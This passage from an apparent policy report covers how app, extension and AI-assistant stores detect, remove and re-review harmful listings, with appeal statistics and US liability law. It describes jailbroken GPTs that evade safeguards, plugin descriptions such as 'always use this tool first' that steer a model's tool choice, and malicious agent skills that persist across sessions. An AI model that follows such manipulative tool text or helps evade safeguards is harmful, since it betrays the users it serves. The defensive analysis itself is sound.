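In Hsu and colleagues' data, users didn't warn one another about malware by giving it bad ratings. Among extensions with ratings, the median score was 5 stars for harmless extensions and 4.997 for malware. About half of the malicious extensions had no ratings. Fake reviews may have raised some scores, but the researchers doubt that they were common, because so many of these extensions had no reviews. More likely, users were satisfied because the extension did what it advertised and they couldn't see what else it did.

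Fake ratings are a large industry. IBTimes UK reported that Apple identified close to 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews in 2025. A store that used star ratings to decide which listings to vet first would therefore often be relying on ratings that developers had bought.

The text of reviews is more useful than the star ratings. Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) describes software that scans reviews for complaints suggesting an app breaks the rules, and refers suspicious apps to human reviewers. A complaint such as "it charged me twice after I cancelled" gives those reviewers something to check, even if the app averages 4.8 stars.

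Ratings are also scarce for assistants. Shen and colleagues found that 68% of misused GPTs had no reviews. Those with reviews scored somewhat lower on average than other GPTs, unlike malicious extensions. They suggest that the model's safeguards may have blocked some of the forbidden answers. If so, the low scores came from users who didn't get what they wanted, and forbidden assistants that work well may be harder to find by their ratings.

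### Official notices

The EU's Digital Services Act requires stores to let people report illegal content. In the first half of 2025, Apple received 2,120 such reports about its App Store. About 72% alleged intellectual property infringement, such as a copied game, while 278 concerned illegal services and 111 concerned consumer protection or privacy. Only two came from trusted flaggers, expert organisations whose reports get priority under the Act.

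Apple acted on 496 of the notices, or 23%, typically within four days. Of the rest, some were still pending, some weren't about illegal content, and some involved intellectual property disputes, which the parties usually settle without Apple. Government authorities also sent 13 orders to act against illegal services, and Apple typically complied the same day.

These notices were a minor source of removals. Apple took down 48,205 apps in its EU stores in those six months, mostly in a clean-up of outdated apps. The 496 notices would account for only about 1% of that total even if each had removed a different app. The notice system suits people who know their rights have been violated, such as the owner of a copied game.

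### Outside researchers

Security firms often find what users and stores miss. In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, an extension with more than 1.6 million installations, after the firm Stripe OLT found hidden code for collecting browsing history. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension* (2026) reports that the code was switched off and that nobody had found evidence of data leaving users' browsers. Ratings and complaints were unlikely to reveal the code, because no user had yet noticed any harm.

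Google says it works with outside researchers and pays for reports of some threats. But researchers choose what to examine, and they give popular stores most of their attention. Chaudhry and colleagues found 11 malicious extensions, with almost 134,000 users, in the store for Microsoft's Edge browser. Google had already removed the Chrome versions for malware, yet the Edge versions stayed up for another 551 days on average. Microsoft had not used Google's removals as a warning, but when the researchers reported the seven extensions that were still malicious and available in December 2025, it removed five within a day.

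### Choosing what to investigate, and what to remove

A store also has to check whether a problem found in one listing appears in others. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions with an identical main script. Google removed three of them for policy violations, one each in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. If reviewers had searched for the same code after the first removal, they could have examined all nine together.

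Deciding whether to remove an extension is harder when its developer is honest. Outside researchers found the 184 vulnerable extensions by March 2021. Two years later, 116 were still in the store, and at least 78 had never received an update and so remained vulnerable. They had more than 450,000 users. Removing them at once would have deprived people of useful tools because of attacks that might never happen. A store could instead give the developer a deadline, warn users when it passes, and delist the extension if nobody repairs it.

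Monitoring the most popular items first would work especially well for GPTs. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the top 1% of GPTs accounted for 90% of daily use. If one early estimate of about 159,000 active GPTs was right, reviewers could cover most of the GPT Store's use by monitoring about 1,600.

### Installed copies and the people who have them

Google can disable a Chrome extension that a user has already installed, because each browser regularly contacts Google's update servers. Google says it immediately removes extensions that pose a severe risk from the store and disables them in every browser. For other dangerous extensions, Chrome shows a warning on its extensions page and in Safety Check, and lets the user decide whether to keep them.

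Extensions that Google doesn't disable can keep running for years. ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* warned that people who had installed the 17 extensions were still at risk after Google, Mozilla and Microsoft delisted them. Windows Central's *Millions of users were unknowingly tracked* gave similar advice about a seven-year spying campaign and recommended updating the browser, which can activate built-in lists of blocked extensions. Netskope found that installed copies of AI Sidebar went on receiving updates once it was back in the store, so they evidently survived its removal in January.

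Users often have to find out for themselves whether they are affected. Malwarebytes' *How to find and remove credential-stealing Chrome extensions* explains that researchers typically publish a list of names and identifiers for users to compare with what they have installed. Names aren't unique, so a user could delete a legitimate extension instead of the malicious one imitating it. The 32-letter identifier is reliable, but few people will ever look it up.

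Disabling an extension doesn't undo what it has already done. If it stole passwords, its users need to change them, and a message that only says the extension is "no longer supported" won't tell them that. A useful notice would name the extension, give the dates when it was harmful, list the data it could have taken and explain what to do next. The store has most of this information by the time it decides to remove the extension.

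### Developers who return

Delisting a product doesn't always lead to action against its developer. Hsu and colleagues found one developer who had had 1,041 extensions removed for malware and still had 434 in the store. Those 434 may have been harmless, but a person should have checked them after the first few hundred removals. Thirty developers had more than 100 malicious extensions each.

The products themselves also return. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that had returned to the Chrome Web Store after being removed and that Google had labelled as malware at some point. Earlier reports had described malware removals as permanent. One extension, for watching a Chinese video site, disappeared and returned several times between 2022 and 2024 without a new version. Google removed it again in July 2024 but labelled it malware only in March 2025. Some of the 104 returns may have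 corrected mistaken removals. AI Sidebar's removal was not a mistake, since its publisher later acknowledged the earlier data collection in the extension's privacy policy.

A returning extension should at least lose its earlier advantages. The store could reset its rating and have a person read every update for, say, a year. AI Sidebar's operator released clean versions from February to June before adding the sales link, so a probation of a few weeks would have ended too early to catch it.

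### What the operator of an assistant can see

OpenAI stores the conversations people have with custom GPTs, so it can look for harm directly instead of waiting for a complaint. This matters most for assistants that violate policy, because their users have little reason to report them.

OpenAI has monitored conversations for years. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), software flagged content that might break the rules, and human reviewers checked that the software worked correctly. OpenAI warned, suspended or banned users who repeatedly made forbidden requests. A store could count the same flags for each assistant instead of each user. Suppose the software flags 0.5% of conversations with a typical homework assistant. If it flags 250 of another homework assistant's 5,000 conversations in a month, or 5%, the store has good reason to investigate, even if nobody has complained.

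The method is weaker for rarely used assistants, and most are rarely used. Shen and colleagues found that 89% of normal GPTs had 100 interactions or fewer. Over 20 conversations, an assistant with a true rate of 5% has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once, but about 10% of typical assistants would be flagged too. In a store with 100,000 rarely used assistants, investigating every one with a single flag would produce thousands of false alarms. The store would learn more about these assistants by running its own test prompts than by waiting for real users.

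Monitoring reduces users' privacy, because people tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Someone who asks a legal assistant how to leave a violent partner may stop asking if a stranger could read the conversation. Stored conversations also attract thieves. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) describes AI Sidebar and a similar extension, both of which existed largely to collect such conversations. The second had 600,000 users and Google's "Featured" badge.

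A store can get much of the benefit of monitoring conversations without having people read them all. Software could count flagged conversations for each assistant and delete the details after a short time. Staff would open individual conversations, with the user's name removed, only when an assistant's count was unusually high or a user reported one. Reviewers would sometimes lack the context to tell a crime novel from a real threat, but they could settle many of these cases by testing the assistant themselves, which doesn't require reading anyone's private conversation.

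The operator still can't see what happens to data after a GPT passes it to an outside service. Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026) studied such connections in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*. According to a summary by Rodriguez and colleagues, they found that many of the services collect extensive personal data and that the GPTs' privacy policies often fail to disclose this properly. A registry such as ClawHub has access to even less information than OpenAI, because its skills run in agents on other people's computers and the conversations never reach it.

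### Removals from the GPT Store

OpenAI can stop a custom GPT for everybody at once because custom GPTs run on OpenAI's own servers. Outsiders know about its removals mostly from researchers who checked whether particular GPTs were still available, an imperfect method because GPTs can disappear for other reasons. Of the 10,000 most popular GPTs that Zhang and colleagues looked up in February 2024, 2,294 were no longer publicly accessible, but the researchers note that their creators may have deleted them or made them private.

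Within two weeks of Shen and colleagues' first report, 1,316 of the 1,804 reported GPTs disappeared. OpenAI almost certainly removed them, since this was the largest removal of misused GPTs in eight months of observation and normal GPTs showed no comparable spike in removals. OpenAI gradually took down more in the following weeks, but the researchers found another 247 misused GPTs by November, which suggests that one large removal wasn't enough.

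There is weaker evidence that OpenAI removed the seven GPTs that disappeared after Rodriguez and colleagues sent their report. If the team reported most of the 459 violating GPTs it found, creators deleting their own work could account for seven disappearances in two weeks. OpenAI required a separate form for each GPT. A store could instead accept a spreadsheet with links and transcripts, and check a sample before deciding how far to trust the rest.

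Some removed GPTs came back. "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" disappeared around 31 July 2024, and on 3 August its creator published "Vortex GPT". Shen and colleagues found five creators who did this. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers treated each account as a different person and so couldn't recognise anyone who returned under a new one.

Banning accounts would prevent fewer violations among GPTs than among malicious skills, where a few accounts published most of the harmful items. About 92% of the creators of misused GPTs had made only one. The exceptions are easy to spot, such as an account that published 97 GPTs in four hours, all for evading AI detectors. High output doesn't prove bad intent, but it is a reason to review an account. In *Do No Harm?*, one account had published 690 medical GPTs, so reviewing it would have covered 11% of those in the study.

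When OpenAI removes a plugin with an MCP server, it can stop ChatGPT from contacting the server but can't shut the server down. If the user has given the plugin's creator access to their mailbox, that access continues until the user or the mail provider cancels it. A removal notice should therefore remind users to cancel that access.

### Skills that keep working after delisting

Liu and colleagues reported 157 malicious skills to registries, which had removed 147 of them by the time the researchers submitted their paper and removed the other ten later. Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that the registries respond to good reports, but point out that the skills had gone undetected for three months.

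Delisting a skill doesn't affect the copies people have already installed. Installing a skill usually copies its folder to the user's computer, and the agent then reads it from there and doesn't need to contact the registry again. The registries in this study mainly linked to folders on GitHub, where a delisted skill may still be available to anyone with the link.

Deleting the folder may not be enough either. Guo and colleagues describe a malicious skill that changes what the agent does at startup. After the user runs it once, every later session downloads and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never uses the skill again. That user also needs to clean the agent's settings, and probably needs to change any passwords the agent could reach.

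The companies that make agents could provide the missing off switch for installed skills. Each time an agent starts, it could compute a fingerprint of every installed skill and compare it with a list of skills that registries have removed as malicious. Fingerprints miss reworded attacks, but they work much better for installed copies, which normally stay as they were when the registry listed them. The agent could disable any skill that matches and show the user why. It could do the comparison on the user's computer so that nobody else would learn which skills were installed.

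## Wrongful removals, appeals and the store's own interests

A store that acts quickly on reports will sometimes act against the wrong product. In early August 2026, Apple briefly removed the messaging app Telegram from the App Store after an anonymous report of illegal content that someone had planted, according to PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*. Telegram is big enough to get attention when this happens, but a small developer has to rely on the appeals process and may lose its customers while it waits.

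Stricter screening also produces more false alarms, as the skill scanners did, and when a reviewer wrongly upholds one, the store blocks a lawful product. The operator may be less concerned about that if the product competes with one of its own.

### How often Apple reverses itself

Developers appealed 26,305 app removals in 2025, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. It restored about 5% of the terminated accounts whose owners appealed. Apple says most appeals fail because most of the removals and terminations being appealed involved fraud or, for apps, other illegality.

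That may well be true, but the argument is partly circular. Developers accused of fraud usually appeal because they dispute the accusation, so the accusation can't prove that their appeals deserved to fail.

The EU's platform-to-business regulation requires Apple to report how it handles complaints from businesses that use its store. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* records 48 complaints between July 2024 and July 2025, all about restricted or suspended apps or terminated accounts. Apple upheld 43 of its decisions and reversed five, taking just under four days on average.

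In three of the five reversals, the developer had sent information that addressed the violation. In the other two, Apple investigated and found evidence for keeping accounts it had flagged for termination. Only those two look like mistakes by Apple, while the first three look more like second chances. Since 2020, Apple has reversed 22 of 211 such decisions.

Apple also reports complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act, and PPC Land gives the results for the first half of 2026.

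| Complaints to Apple | Number | Fully or partly reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| App removals, worldwide, 2025 | 26,305 | 423 | 1.6% |
| Account terminations, worldwide, 2025 | 10,127 | 499 | 4.9% |
| Platform-to-business complaints, EU, 2024–25 | 48 | 5 | 10% |
| Removals or reduced visibility, EU, first half of 2026 | 828 | 268 | 32% |
| Account suspensions or terminations, EU, first half of 2026 | 370 | 8 | 2.2% |

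The 32% is probably a poor guide to app decisions, because Apple's complaint figures combine several systems, including those for deleted user reviews and restricted advertisements, as Apple explained in its 2025 report under the Act. Someone whose review of a restaurant app was deleted as spam presumably has a better chance of winning a complaint than a developer accused of fraud. The rate is close to the average for online platforms in the EU, which overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*).

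### What the figures leave open

These percentages cover only contested decisions, so they are not error rates. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025 and restored 423 on appeal. The published figures are consistent with very different error rates. If every mistaken removal led to a successful appeal, Apple was wrong about 0.25% of the time. But if 2% of the removals were mistaken, there were about 3,300 mistakes and the appeals process corrected only about one in eight.

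The number of appeals doesn't show how many removals were wrongful. Apple received 26,224 appeals in 2024, almost the same number as in 2025, although it removed only half as many apps in 2024 (MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data*). Many of the extra removals in 2025 were outdated apps, whose developers had probably lost interest, or fraudulent ones, whose developers may find it easier to start again than to appeal. Some honest developers may also have given up because so few appeals succeed.

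Apple doesn't publish error rates for its automated tools either. According to PPC Land, Apple argues that such rates are irrelevant because people make the final decisions. But a reviewer with a few minutes per app may tend to agree with the software's flags, and so can miss its mistakes.

### Rave and SharePlay

Developers who think Apple has treated them unfairly get little help from their contracts. Musi, a music app that played content from YouTube, sued Apple for removing it in 2024 after complaints from YouTube and the music industry. Musi argued that Apple first had to review YouTube's complaint and form a reasonable belief that the app infringed somebody's rights. The *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) rejected this argument because Apple's developer agreement lets Apple remove an app "at any time, with or without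 cause" as long as it gives notice. The court cited a similar ruling about Mozilla, which had disabled a company's Firefox add-ons.

Rave, a Canadian company, is relying on competition law instead. Its app lets people on different devices watch videos together and chat about them. Apple removed it in August 2025, and in May 2026 Rave sued in a US federal court, demanding reinstatement and hundreds of millions of dollars. Nellis reported for Reuters that Rave had also filed cases in Canada, Russia, the Netherlands and Brazil.

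Rave alleges that Apple wanted to protect SharePlay, its own co-viewing service, which works only on Apple devices. Rave earned most of its money from advertising, so Apple received no commission from it. Bloomberg Law's *Rave Sues Apple for Kicking Its Co-Viewing Product Off App Store* (2026) reports that Rave also accuses Apple of suppressing its downloads, revoking its developer credentials and labelling its software as malware. Rave says 11.4 million users lost access to their accounts because Apple also switched off the sign-in service they used.

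Apple has said much less in public and didn't immediately comment when Rave sued. According to Rave's complaint, Apple gave "dishonest or fraudulent activity" as the reason for the removal. At Apple's request, a judge has since moved the American case to Northern California, where Musi lost (AppleInsider's *Rave's anti-Sherlocking suit delayed as Apple gets it moved to California* (2026)). The Musi ruling doesn't decide Rave's case, because a removal that a contract permits can still break competition law.

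The fullest public argument against Rave is the news site AppleInsider's *SharePlay is not why co-streaming app Rave was kicked off*. It describes years of user complaints about pornography, scams and child sexual abuse material in Rave's public viewing rooms, which were open to 13-year-olds. Google had also removed the app for a time, citing security and malware. AppleInsider adds that Apple often copies other companies' features but leaves their apps in the store, and that Apple hasn't banned Spotify or Netflix.

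These are good reasons to doubt that SharePlay explains the removal, especially as Apple launched SharePlay four years earlier. But poor moderation isn't obviously "dishonest or fraudulent activity", and Rave says Apple cited only one vague clause. If moderation was the problem, Apple could have said so and set a deadline for fixing it. Rave has since added age verification and automated moderation, and AppleInsider reports that Rave's users now complain about unfair bans.

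In another competition case, Elon Musk's companies accused Apple of suppressing apps such as his chatbot Grok. The case will probably end without a ruling, because the companies moved to drop it in September (Bonk (2026), in *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*).

### Security as a reason for control

Courts accept security as a legitimate reason for a store to control what it distributes. In Epic's case against Apple over iPhone apps, both the trial judge in 2021 and the appeal court in 2023 did so. Apple still lost on its rule that stopped developers from telling users about other ways to pay.

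The EU demands more proof. Its Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest platforms, requires Apple to allow other app stores on the iPhone. Apple may restrict them to protect its devices, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. Apple challenged its designation under the Act and lost in July 2026.

Warnings to users can also serve commercial ends. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for limiting developers' freedom to direct users to offers outside the App Store, a practice known as steering. A year later, Coalition for App Fairness' *DMA Health Check* complained that Apple still showed a warning screen designed to discourage people from following links to such offers. The coalition campaigns for developers, so it isn't neutral. In August 2026 Apple announced new EU terms and said they resolve its disagreements with the Commission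 over business terms and alternative distribution (PPC Land's *Apple kills EU per-install fee for 5% commission on non-App Store sales* (2026)).

### OpenAI as referee and competitor

OpenAI has a more direct stake in what its store lists than Apple usually does, because it also makes the model and the chatbot that plugins run in. Its guidelines require plugins to offer something "not natively supported by the products’ built-in capabilities". This rule helps users by keeping the store from filling up with plugins that only repackage what ChatGPT can already do.

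But OpenAI decides what ChatGPT can do, and plugins must keep meeting the guidelines to stay listed. Suppose a small firm's plugin for turning recordings into meeting minutes becomes popular, and OpenAI then builds the same function into ChatGPT. Read literally, the rule would let OpenAI remove the plugin even though its creator had changed nothing. According to AppleInsider, Apple at least leaves the original app in the store. OpenAI may never use the rule this way, and could prevent such removals by applying the test only when a plugin is first submitted.

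ChatGPT chooses between plugins partly by reading their names and descriptions, so a creator could write "always use this tool first" and take requests from better products. Under the heading "Fair play", OpenAI's guidelines also ban such instructions, tool names like "pick_me" and "best", and descriptions that invite the model to use a tool more broadly than its purpose justifies.

The ban is sensible, but it only restricts creators. OpenAI trains the model that chooses between plugins. OpenAI also decides which plugins get better placement in the directory or "proactive suggestions" in ChatGPT. It offers these to plugins with high user satisfaction and "strong real-world utility", but doesn't say how it measures either. If the model favoured OpenAI's own tools or its partners' plugins, the bias wouldn't appear in any description. Outsiders could test for it by giving ChatGPT two equivalent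 plugins, repeating a request a few hundred times and swapping the plugins' names halfway through.

The sales rules may matter more to creators. Plugins may sell only physical goods. They can't sell subscriptions or digital content, promote upgrades or link to a checkout page for them, although users may sign in to accounts they already pay for. The ban on links resembles Apple's limits on steering, but Apple took a commission on digital sales, whereas OpenAI doesn't allow plugins to make them. A creator who depends on subscriptions therefore has to find customers elsewhere, while OpenAI sells its own subscription inside ChatGPT.

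### Appealing to OpenAI

A creator whose plugin fails OpenAI's review can appeal by replying to the rejection email. To contest an automated finding about a tool, the creator uses an Appeal button, and the review team considers all the changes held from that scan together. OpenAI pauses automatic updates to the plugin's tools during the appeal, so a creator who needs to correct another tool's description has to wait or withdraw the appeal. Reviewers need a version that stays the same while they judge it, but OpenAI's instructions set no deadline for the decision.

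Custom GPTs have a separate appeal procedure. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* directs creators to a link in the notification email or to an online form. They can't edit or share the GPT until OpenAI decides or they cancel the appeal, and again there is no deadline for the decision. The paragraph on denied appeals is a copy of the one on successful appeals, so it gives unsuccessful creators no advice. Most custom GPTs are due to stop working on 11 December, which may be before OpenAI decides a recent appeal.

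OpenAI's general policy, *Transparency & content moderation*, commits the company to little more. Under it, OpenAI "may notify" people of its reasons and "may reassess" a decision. The policy gives no figures on appeals or reversals, so outsiders can't calculate even the kind of percentage that Apple publishes.

The remaining evidence is creators' own accounts, which are one-sided and come from people with a reason to complain. In *My GPT has been banned*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a creator reports that a GPT for correcting code in the statistics program Stata was banned for harmful content after more than 10,000 uses. The creator offered to change whatever was wrong but received only automatic messages. The owner of a delisted GPT for legal information couldn't find the appeal button that the documentation described (*Appeal button in Custom GPTs is not displayed*). In *Appeal process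 for GPT publication now takes painfully long and changed*, creators describe waiting weeks for an answer.

The new directory has produced similar complaints. In November 2026, thread titles on OpenAI's community forum included one about scans that never finish and another about a plugin rejected for accepting the names of medications and medical conditions, although similar reference plugins are listed. OpenAI bans the collection of protected health information, but a question about a drug doesn't have to identify a patient, so reviewers could easily reach different decisions on similar plugins.

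In an older case, the creator of a 2023 plugin resubmitted it with only its web address changed, and OpenAI rejected it after two weeks. After the creator complained on the forum, a named individual there resolved the problem (*OpenAI Rejecting Code Execution Plugins for no reason*). OpenAI was right to check the plugin again, since a new address can lead to a different program, but creators shouldn't have to rely on luck and a forum post to get a decision corrected.

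### What a fair process needs

When a store rejects an assistant, it should cite the exact rule and show what violated it. This is often easy, because the reviewer can send the test prompt and the assistant's answer. That would have shown the maker of the Stata GPT whether the problem was an instruction, a file or the model. If the problem is malware, the store may have to withhold details that would help an attacker, as the Chrome Web Store does, but it can still show them to whoever hears the appeal.

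A person who took no part in the first decision should review the appeal. They should also run the failed prompt several times, since the assistant may give a bad answer only rarely. When the store's operator sells a competing product, somebody outside the company would be a better judge. The EU's Digital Services Act provides for outside bodies to settle disputes, but nobody took an App Store dispute to one in the first half of 2026.

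Every appeal also needs a deadline. Apple's platform-to-business complaints took four days on average, so a week seems realistic when there are few appeals, though its EU decisions on suspended or terminated accounts took a median of 21 days. Staffing needn't be an obstacle, since 26,305 appeals at half an hour each would take about 13,000 hours a year, the work of seven or eight people, and Apple reported 687 content moderators in mid-2026. A store could leave an item up during the appeal if the dispute is about policy, and take it down if there is a serious risk of harm to users.

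The store should publish its reversal rate for each rule and, separately, for products that compete with its own. It should also have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of removals, including those nobody appealed. If they found 20 mistakes in a sample of 1,000, the true error rate would probably be between 1% and 3%.

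## Who is liable under United States law

Wrongful removals mostly hurt creators, but approving something harmful hurts the store's users. An American user who wants compensation would rely mainly on state law, such as rules on fraud, negligence, defective products and misleading advertising. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, blocks many of these claims against online companies, and courts are still deciding how far it reaches.

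Suppose a stranger creates an assistant called Debt Adviser, and a store approves it. The store promises on its home page that every assistant is "reviewed for safety". A woman with large credit card debts asks Debt Adviser for help. It tells her to stop paying her cards and take out a loan that it picks using rates from an outside loan-comparison service. Penalties and interest cost her $20,000. Debt Adviser also asks for her bank login and passes it to the creator's server, and $8,000 disappears from her account.

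She could sue the creator, the loan-comparison service, the store operator and the company that trained the model. Her claim against the creator is the strongest, since taking someone's bank login by deception and emptying the account is fraud. But she may never find the creator, or may find someone abroad with no assets. If the store verified the creator's identity, she at least has a name to give her lawyer and the police.

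The loan-comparison service probably owes her nothing if its rates were correct. If they were wrong, she could claim negligence, but American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. This limit, called the economic loss rule, also affects her claims against the other parties, because she lost money but was not physically injured. She would seek compensation from the store operator and the model company because they are easier to find and more likely to be able to pay.

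### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but not the network. *In re: Casino-Style Games Litigation*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, a campaign group unrelated to the games company Epic), explains that the law was meant to address early court decisions that had threatened to make companies liable for whatever they hosted. That liability would have pushed companies to remove far too much, stop moderating, or stop hosting other people's material.

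Under the three-part test that courts apply, a company is protected if it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from another party. App stores easily satisfy the first part, and most disputes about them concern the second. Disputes about AI will often concern the third.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decides whether a claim treats a company as a publisher by looking at the legal duty the company allegedly broke. Reviewing, editing, and deciding whether to publish or withdraw material are all publishing. A duty that comes from another source, such as a contract, is not a publisher's duty. A website that carelessly fails to remove an offensive profile is therefore protected, but if it promised the victim that it would remove the profile and didn't, she may be able to sue over the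 broken promise.

### A fake wallet in the App Store

This distinction decided the leading case on a malicious app. Hadona Diep and Ryumei Nagao downloaded Toast Plus from Apple's App Store, believing it was a version of Toast Wallet, a genuine cryptocurrency wallet. According to the trial court's order in *Diep et al v. Apple, Inc* (2022), they alleged that the app collected users' account information and sent their cryptocurrency to thieves. Diep lost about $5,000, and Goldman (2022), in *Section 230 Protect Apple’s App Store from Claims Over Cryptocurrency Theft*, puts Nagao's loss at $500,000. The trial court dismissed all their claims.

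In March 2024 the Ninth Circuit mostly agreed, holding in *Diep v. Apple, Inc.* that Section 230 barred seven of the ten claims, including negligence. Five of the seven were based on Apple approving Toast Plus, monitoring it badly or failing to remove it, which the court called "quintessential" publication decisions. The other two relied on state laws that require reasonable security for personal data. The court left open whether Section 230 always bars such claims, but found that the plaintiffs hadn't described any injury independent of Apple's role in monitoring apps.

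The remaining three claims accused Apple of making misleading statements about how safe the App Store was. Section 230 didn't cover those statements because Apple wrote them itself. The court sent these claims back so that the plaintiffs could describe them in more detail, and expressed no opinion on whether the plaintiffs should win. The decision isn't binding precedent, but it applies principles from earlier cases that are.

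Courts have continued to protect decisions about screening. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed claims that Apple had negligently chosen less effective tools for detecting images of child sexual abuse. The judge acknowledged the "profound cruelty" the plaintiffs had suffered but held that Section 230 covered Apple's choice of tools (Swift, 2026, *Apple defeats CSAM claims as US judge says Section 230 bars complaint*).

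If courts treat an assistant store like the App Store, the woman can't win by arguing that a competent reviewer would have rejected Debt Adviser. This holds even if the tool's definition had a field labelled "bank password", which any reviewer should have noticed. Over the stolen login, she could instead claim that the operator's own product was badly designed because it sent a bank password to a stranger without warning her. The victims of Toast Plus used the thieves' own app, whereas an assistant's model fills in the tool's fields and its platform sends them to the creator's server. *Diep* doesn't settle whether that claim would succeed.

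### The casino cases

A store may also lose its protection when it does more than publish. Users of "social casino" apps have sued Apple, Google and Meta over games that imitate slot machines. Players buy virtual chips with real money but can't cash out their winnings. One plaintiff estimates spending $220,000. The apps must use the companies' payment systems, and the companies keep 30% of each purchase.

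The plaintiffs argue that the games are illegal gambling and that the companies broke state laws by handling the payments. In September 2025 Judge Edward Davila ruled that Section 230 didn't bar these claims. The order, *In Re: Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), compares payment processing to hiring workers or paying taxes, which all kinds of businesses do. PayPal, which isn't a publisher, would have the same duty not to process illegal payments.

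The companies also argued that they could obey these laws only by monitoring apps, because nobody keeps a list of social casinos. Davila replied that they could stop processing payments and let developers use other firms. That might cost the companies billions of dollars, but Section 230 applies on this ground only if monitoring is the only way to comply.

MLex's *Meta, Google, Apple denied Section 230 immunity in US casino app litigation* (2025) reports that Davila let the consumer protection claims proceed, except those under California law. California's courts have long refused to hear disputes about gambling losses. Many claims under older gambling laws failed because those laws let players recover money only from the "winner" of a bet, and the companies earn their commission whoever wins.

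Davila let the companies appeal immediately. The Ninth Circuit had dismissed an earlier appeal in May 2024 on procedural grounds. Apple (2026) argues in its April brief that Section 230 has no exception for payments and that the plaintiffs' claims would force it to monitor apps. The companies also call their payment systems "neutral tools" because every app uses the same ones. The plaintiffs replied in July, and EPIC, which supports them, listed no decision from the Ninth Circuit as of September 2026.

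The appeal could also affect stores that don't handle payments, because the parties disagree about what makes a claim treat a company as a publisher. Davila read the precedents as protecting a company if the duty comes from publishing or requires monitoring. EPIC argues that both must be true. If a state required everyone who distributes financial advice to ensure that it is suitable, the duty would apply to banks and brokers too, so it wouldn't come from publishing. But a store could comply only by checking every assistant. Section 230 would therefore protect the store that listed Debt Adviser under Davila's reading but not under EPIC's.

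The payment argument probably won't help the woman. She would need to show that the store handled a payment and find a law that forbids handling it, as gambling laws may do. OpenAI's plugins can't sell subscriptions or digital content, so its directory faces little legal risk of this kind.

### Who wrote the bad advice

So far, the harmful information came from somebody other than the store. Debt Adviser's answers, however, came from a language model, and OpenAI both trains ChatGPT's model and runs its store. If the answers are OpenAI's own content, OpenAI fails the third part of the test and Section 230 doesn't apply.

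Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, holds this view. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company is protected only if it did not contribute to creating or developing the content. A model generates the words of its answers, which seems like a clear contribution, while a search engine mostly shows pages that others have written.

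The counter-argument is that a model is a tool that responds to other people's instructions. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) relies on a Ninth Circuit decision about Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site. The site lost protection for menus that required users to state possibly illegal housing preferences. The court suggested that a site would stay protected if it offered neutral tools and neither encouraged nor required unlawful content. On this view, a chatbot resembles a neutral tool if it gives unlawful answers only when someone steers it towards them.

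The counter-argument is stronger for custom assistants, because the creator's instructions shape every answer. How much this helps the company would presumably depend on what they said. Suppose Debt Adviser gave the same bad advice under three different sets of instructions.

| What the creator wrote | Who seems to have produced the advice to stop paying |
|---|---|
| "Tell every user to stop paying their credit cards" | The creator, since the model only rephrased it |
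| "Recommend bold ways out of debt that banks don't like" | Both, so a court could go either way |
| "Help people who are in debt" | The model |

The parties could test this by giving the plain model the woman's question several times. If it also produced advice to stop paying, the creator's instructions probably made little difference. In Rodriguez and colleagues' tests, plain GPT-4 broke the rules almost as often as the custom GPTs did, so the third row may often apply to bad answers that nobody planned.

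The result could be different if separate companies owned the store and the model, as they often do on Poe. The model's answers would then be content from a party other than the store, even if the creator hadn't caused them. The store might keep its protection while the model company lost it.

As of October 2025, no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content, according to Fortune (2025). Legal experts told Fortune that Section 230 was unlikely to fully shield AI that causes serious harm, especially to children. The Congressional Research Service has analysed how the law might apply to generative AI. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny Section 230 protection to AI companies, but it didn't pass.

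### Defective products and Amazon

A company that loses Section 230 protection is liable only if the woman has a valid claim under state law. Product liability is attractive to plaintiffs because the seller of a defective product can be strictly liable, meaning the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness.

*Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) is the best-known case against an online marketplace. Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon from a Hong Kong seller. The battery exploded and burned her badly. Amazon argued that it wasn't the seller, but a California appeal court held that it could be strictly liable. Amazon had stored the battery in its warehouse, taken the payment, controlled communication with the buyer and shipped the battery in Amazon packaging. Amazon could also press sellers to make their products safer, which is one of the purposes of strict liability. The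 court rejected Amazon's Section 230 defence because the claim rested on Amazon's role in the sale, not on what the listing said.

Other courts have disagreed. In 2019 the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states held that Amazon wasn't the seller of a headlamp that allegedly set a house on fire, because Amazon had never owned it. The Texas Supreme Court ruled similarly in 2021, after a small child swallowed a battery from a remote control bought through Amazon. The court held that Amazon wasn't a seller under Texas law, even though Amazon had stored and delivered the product.

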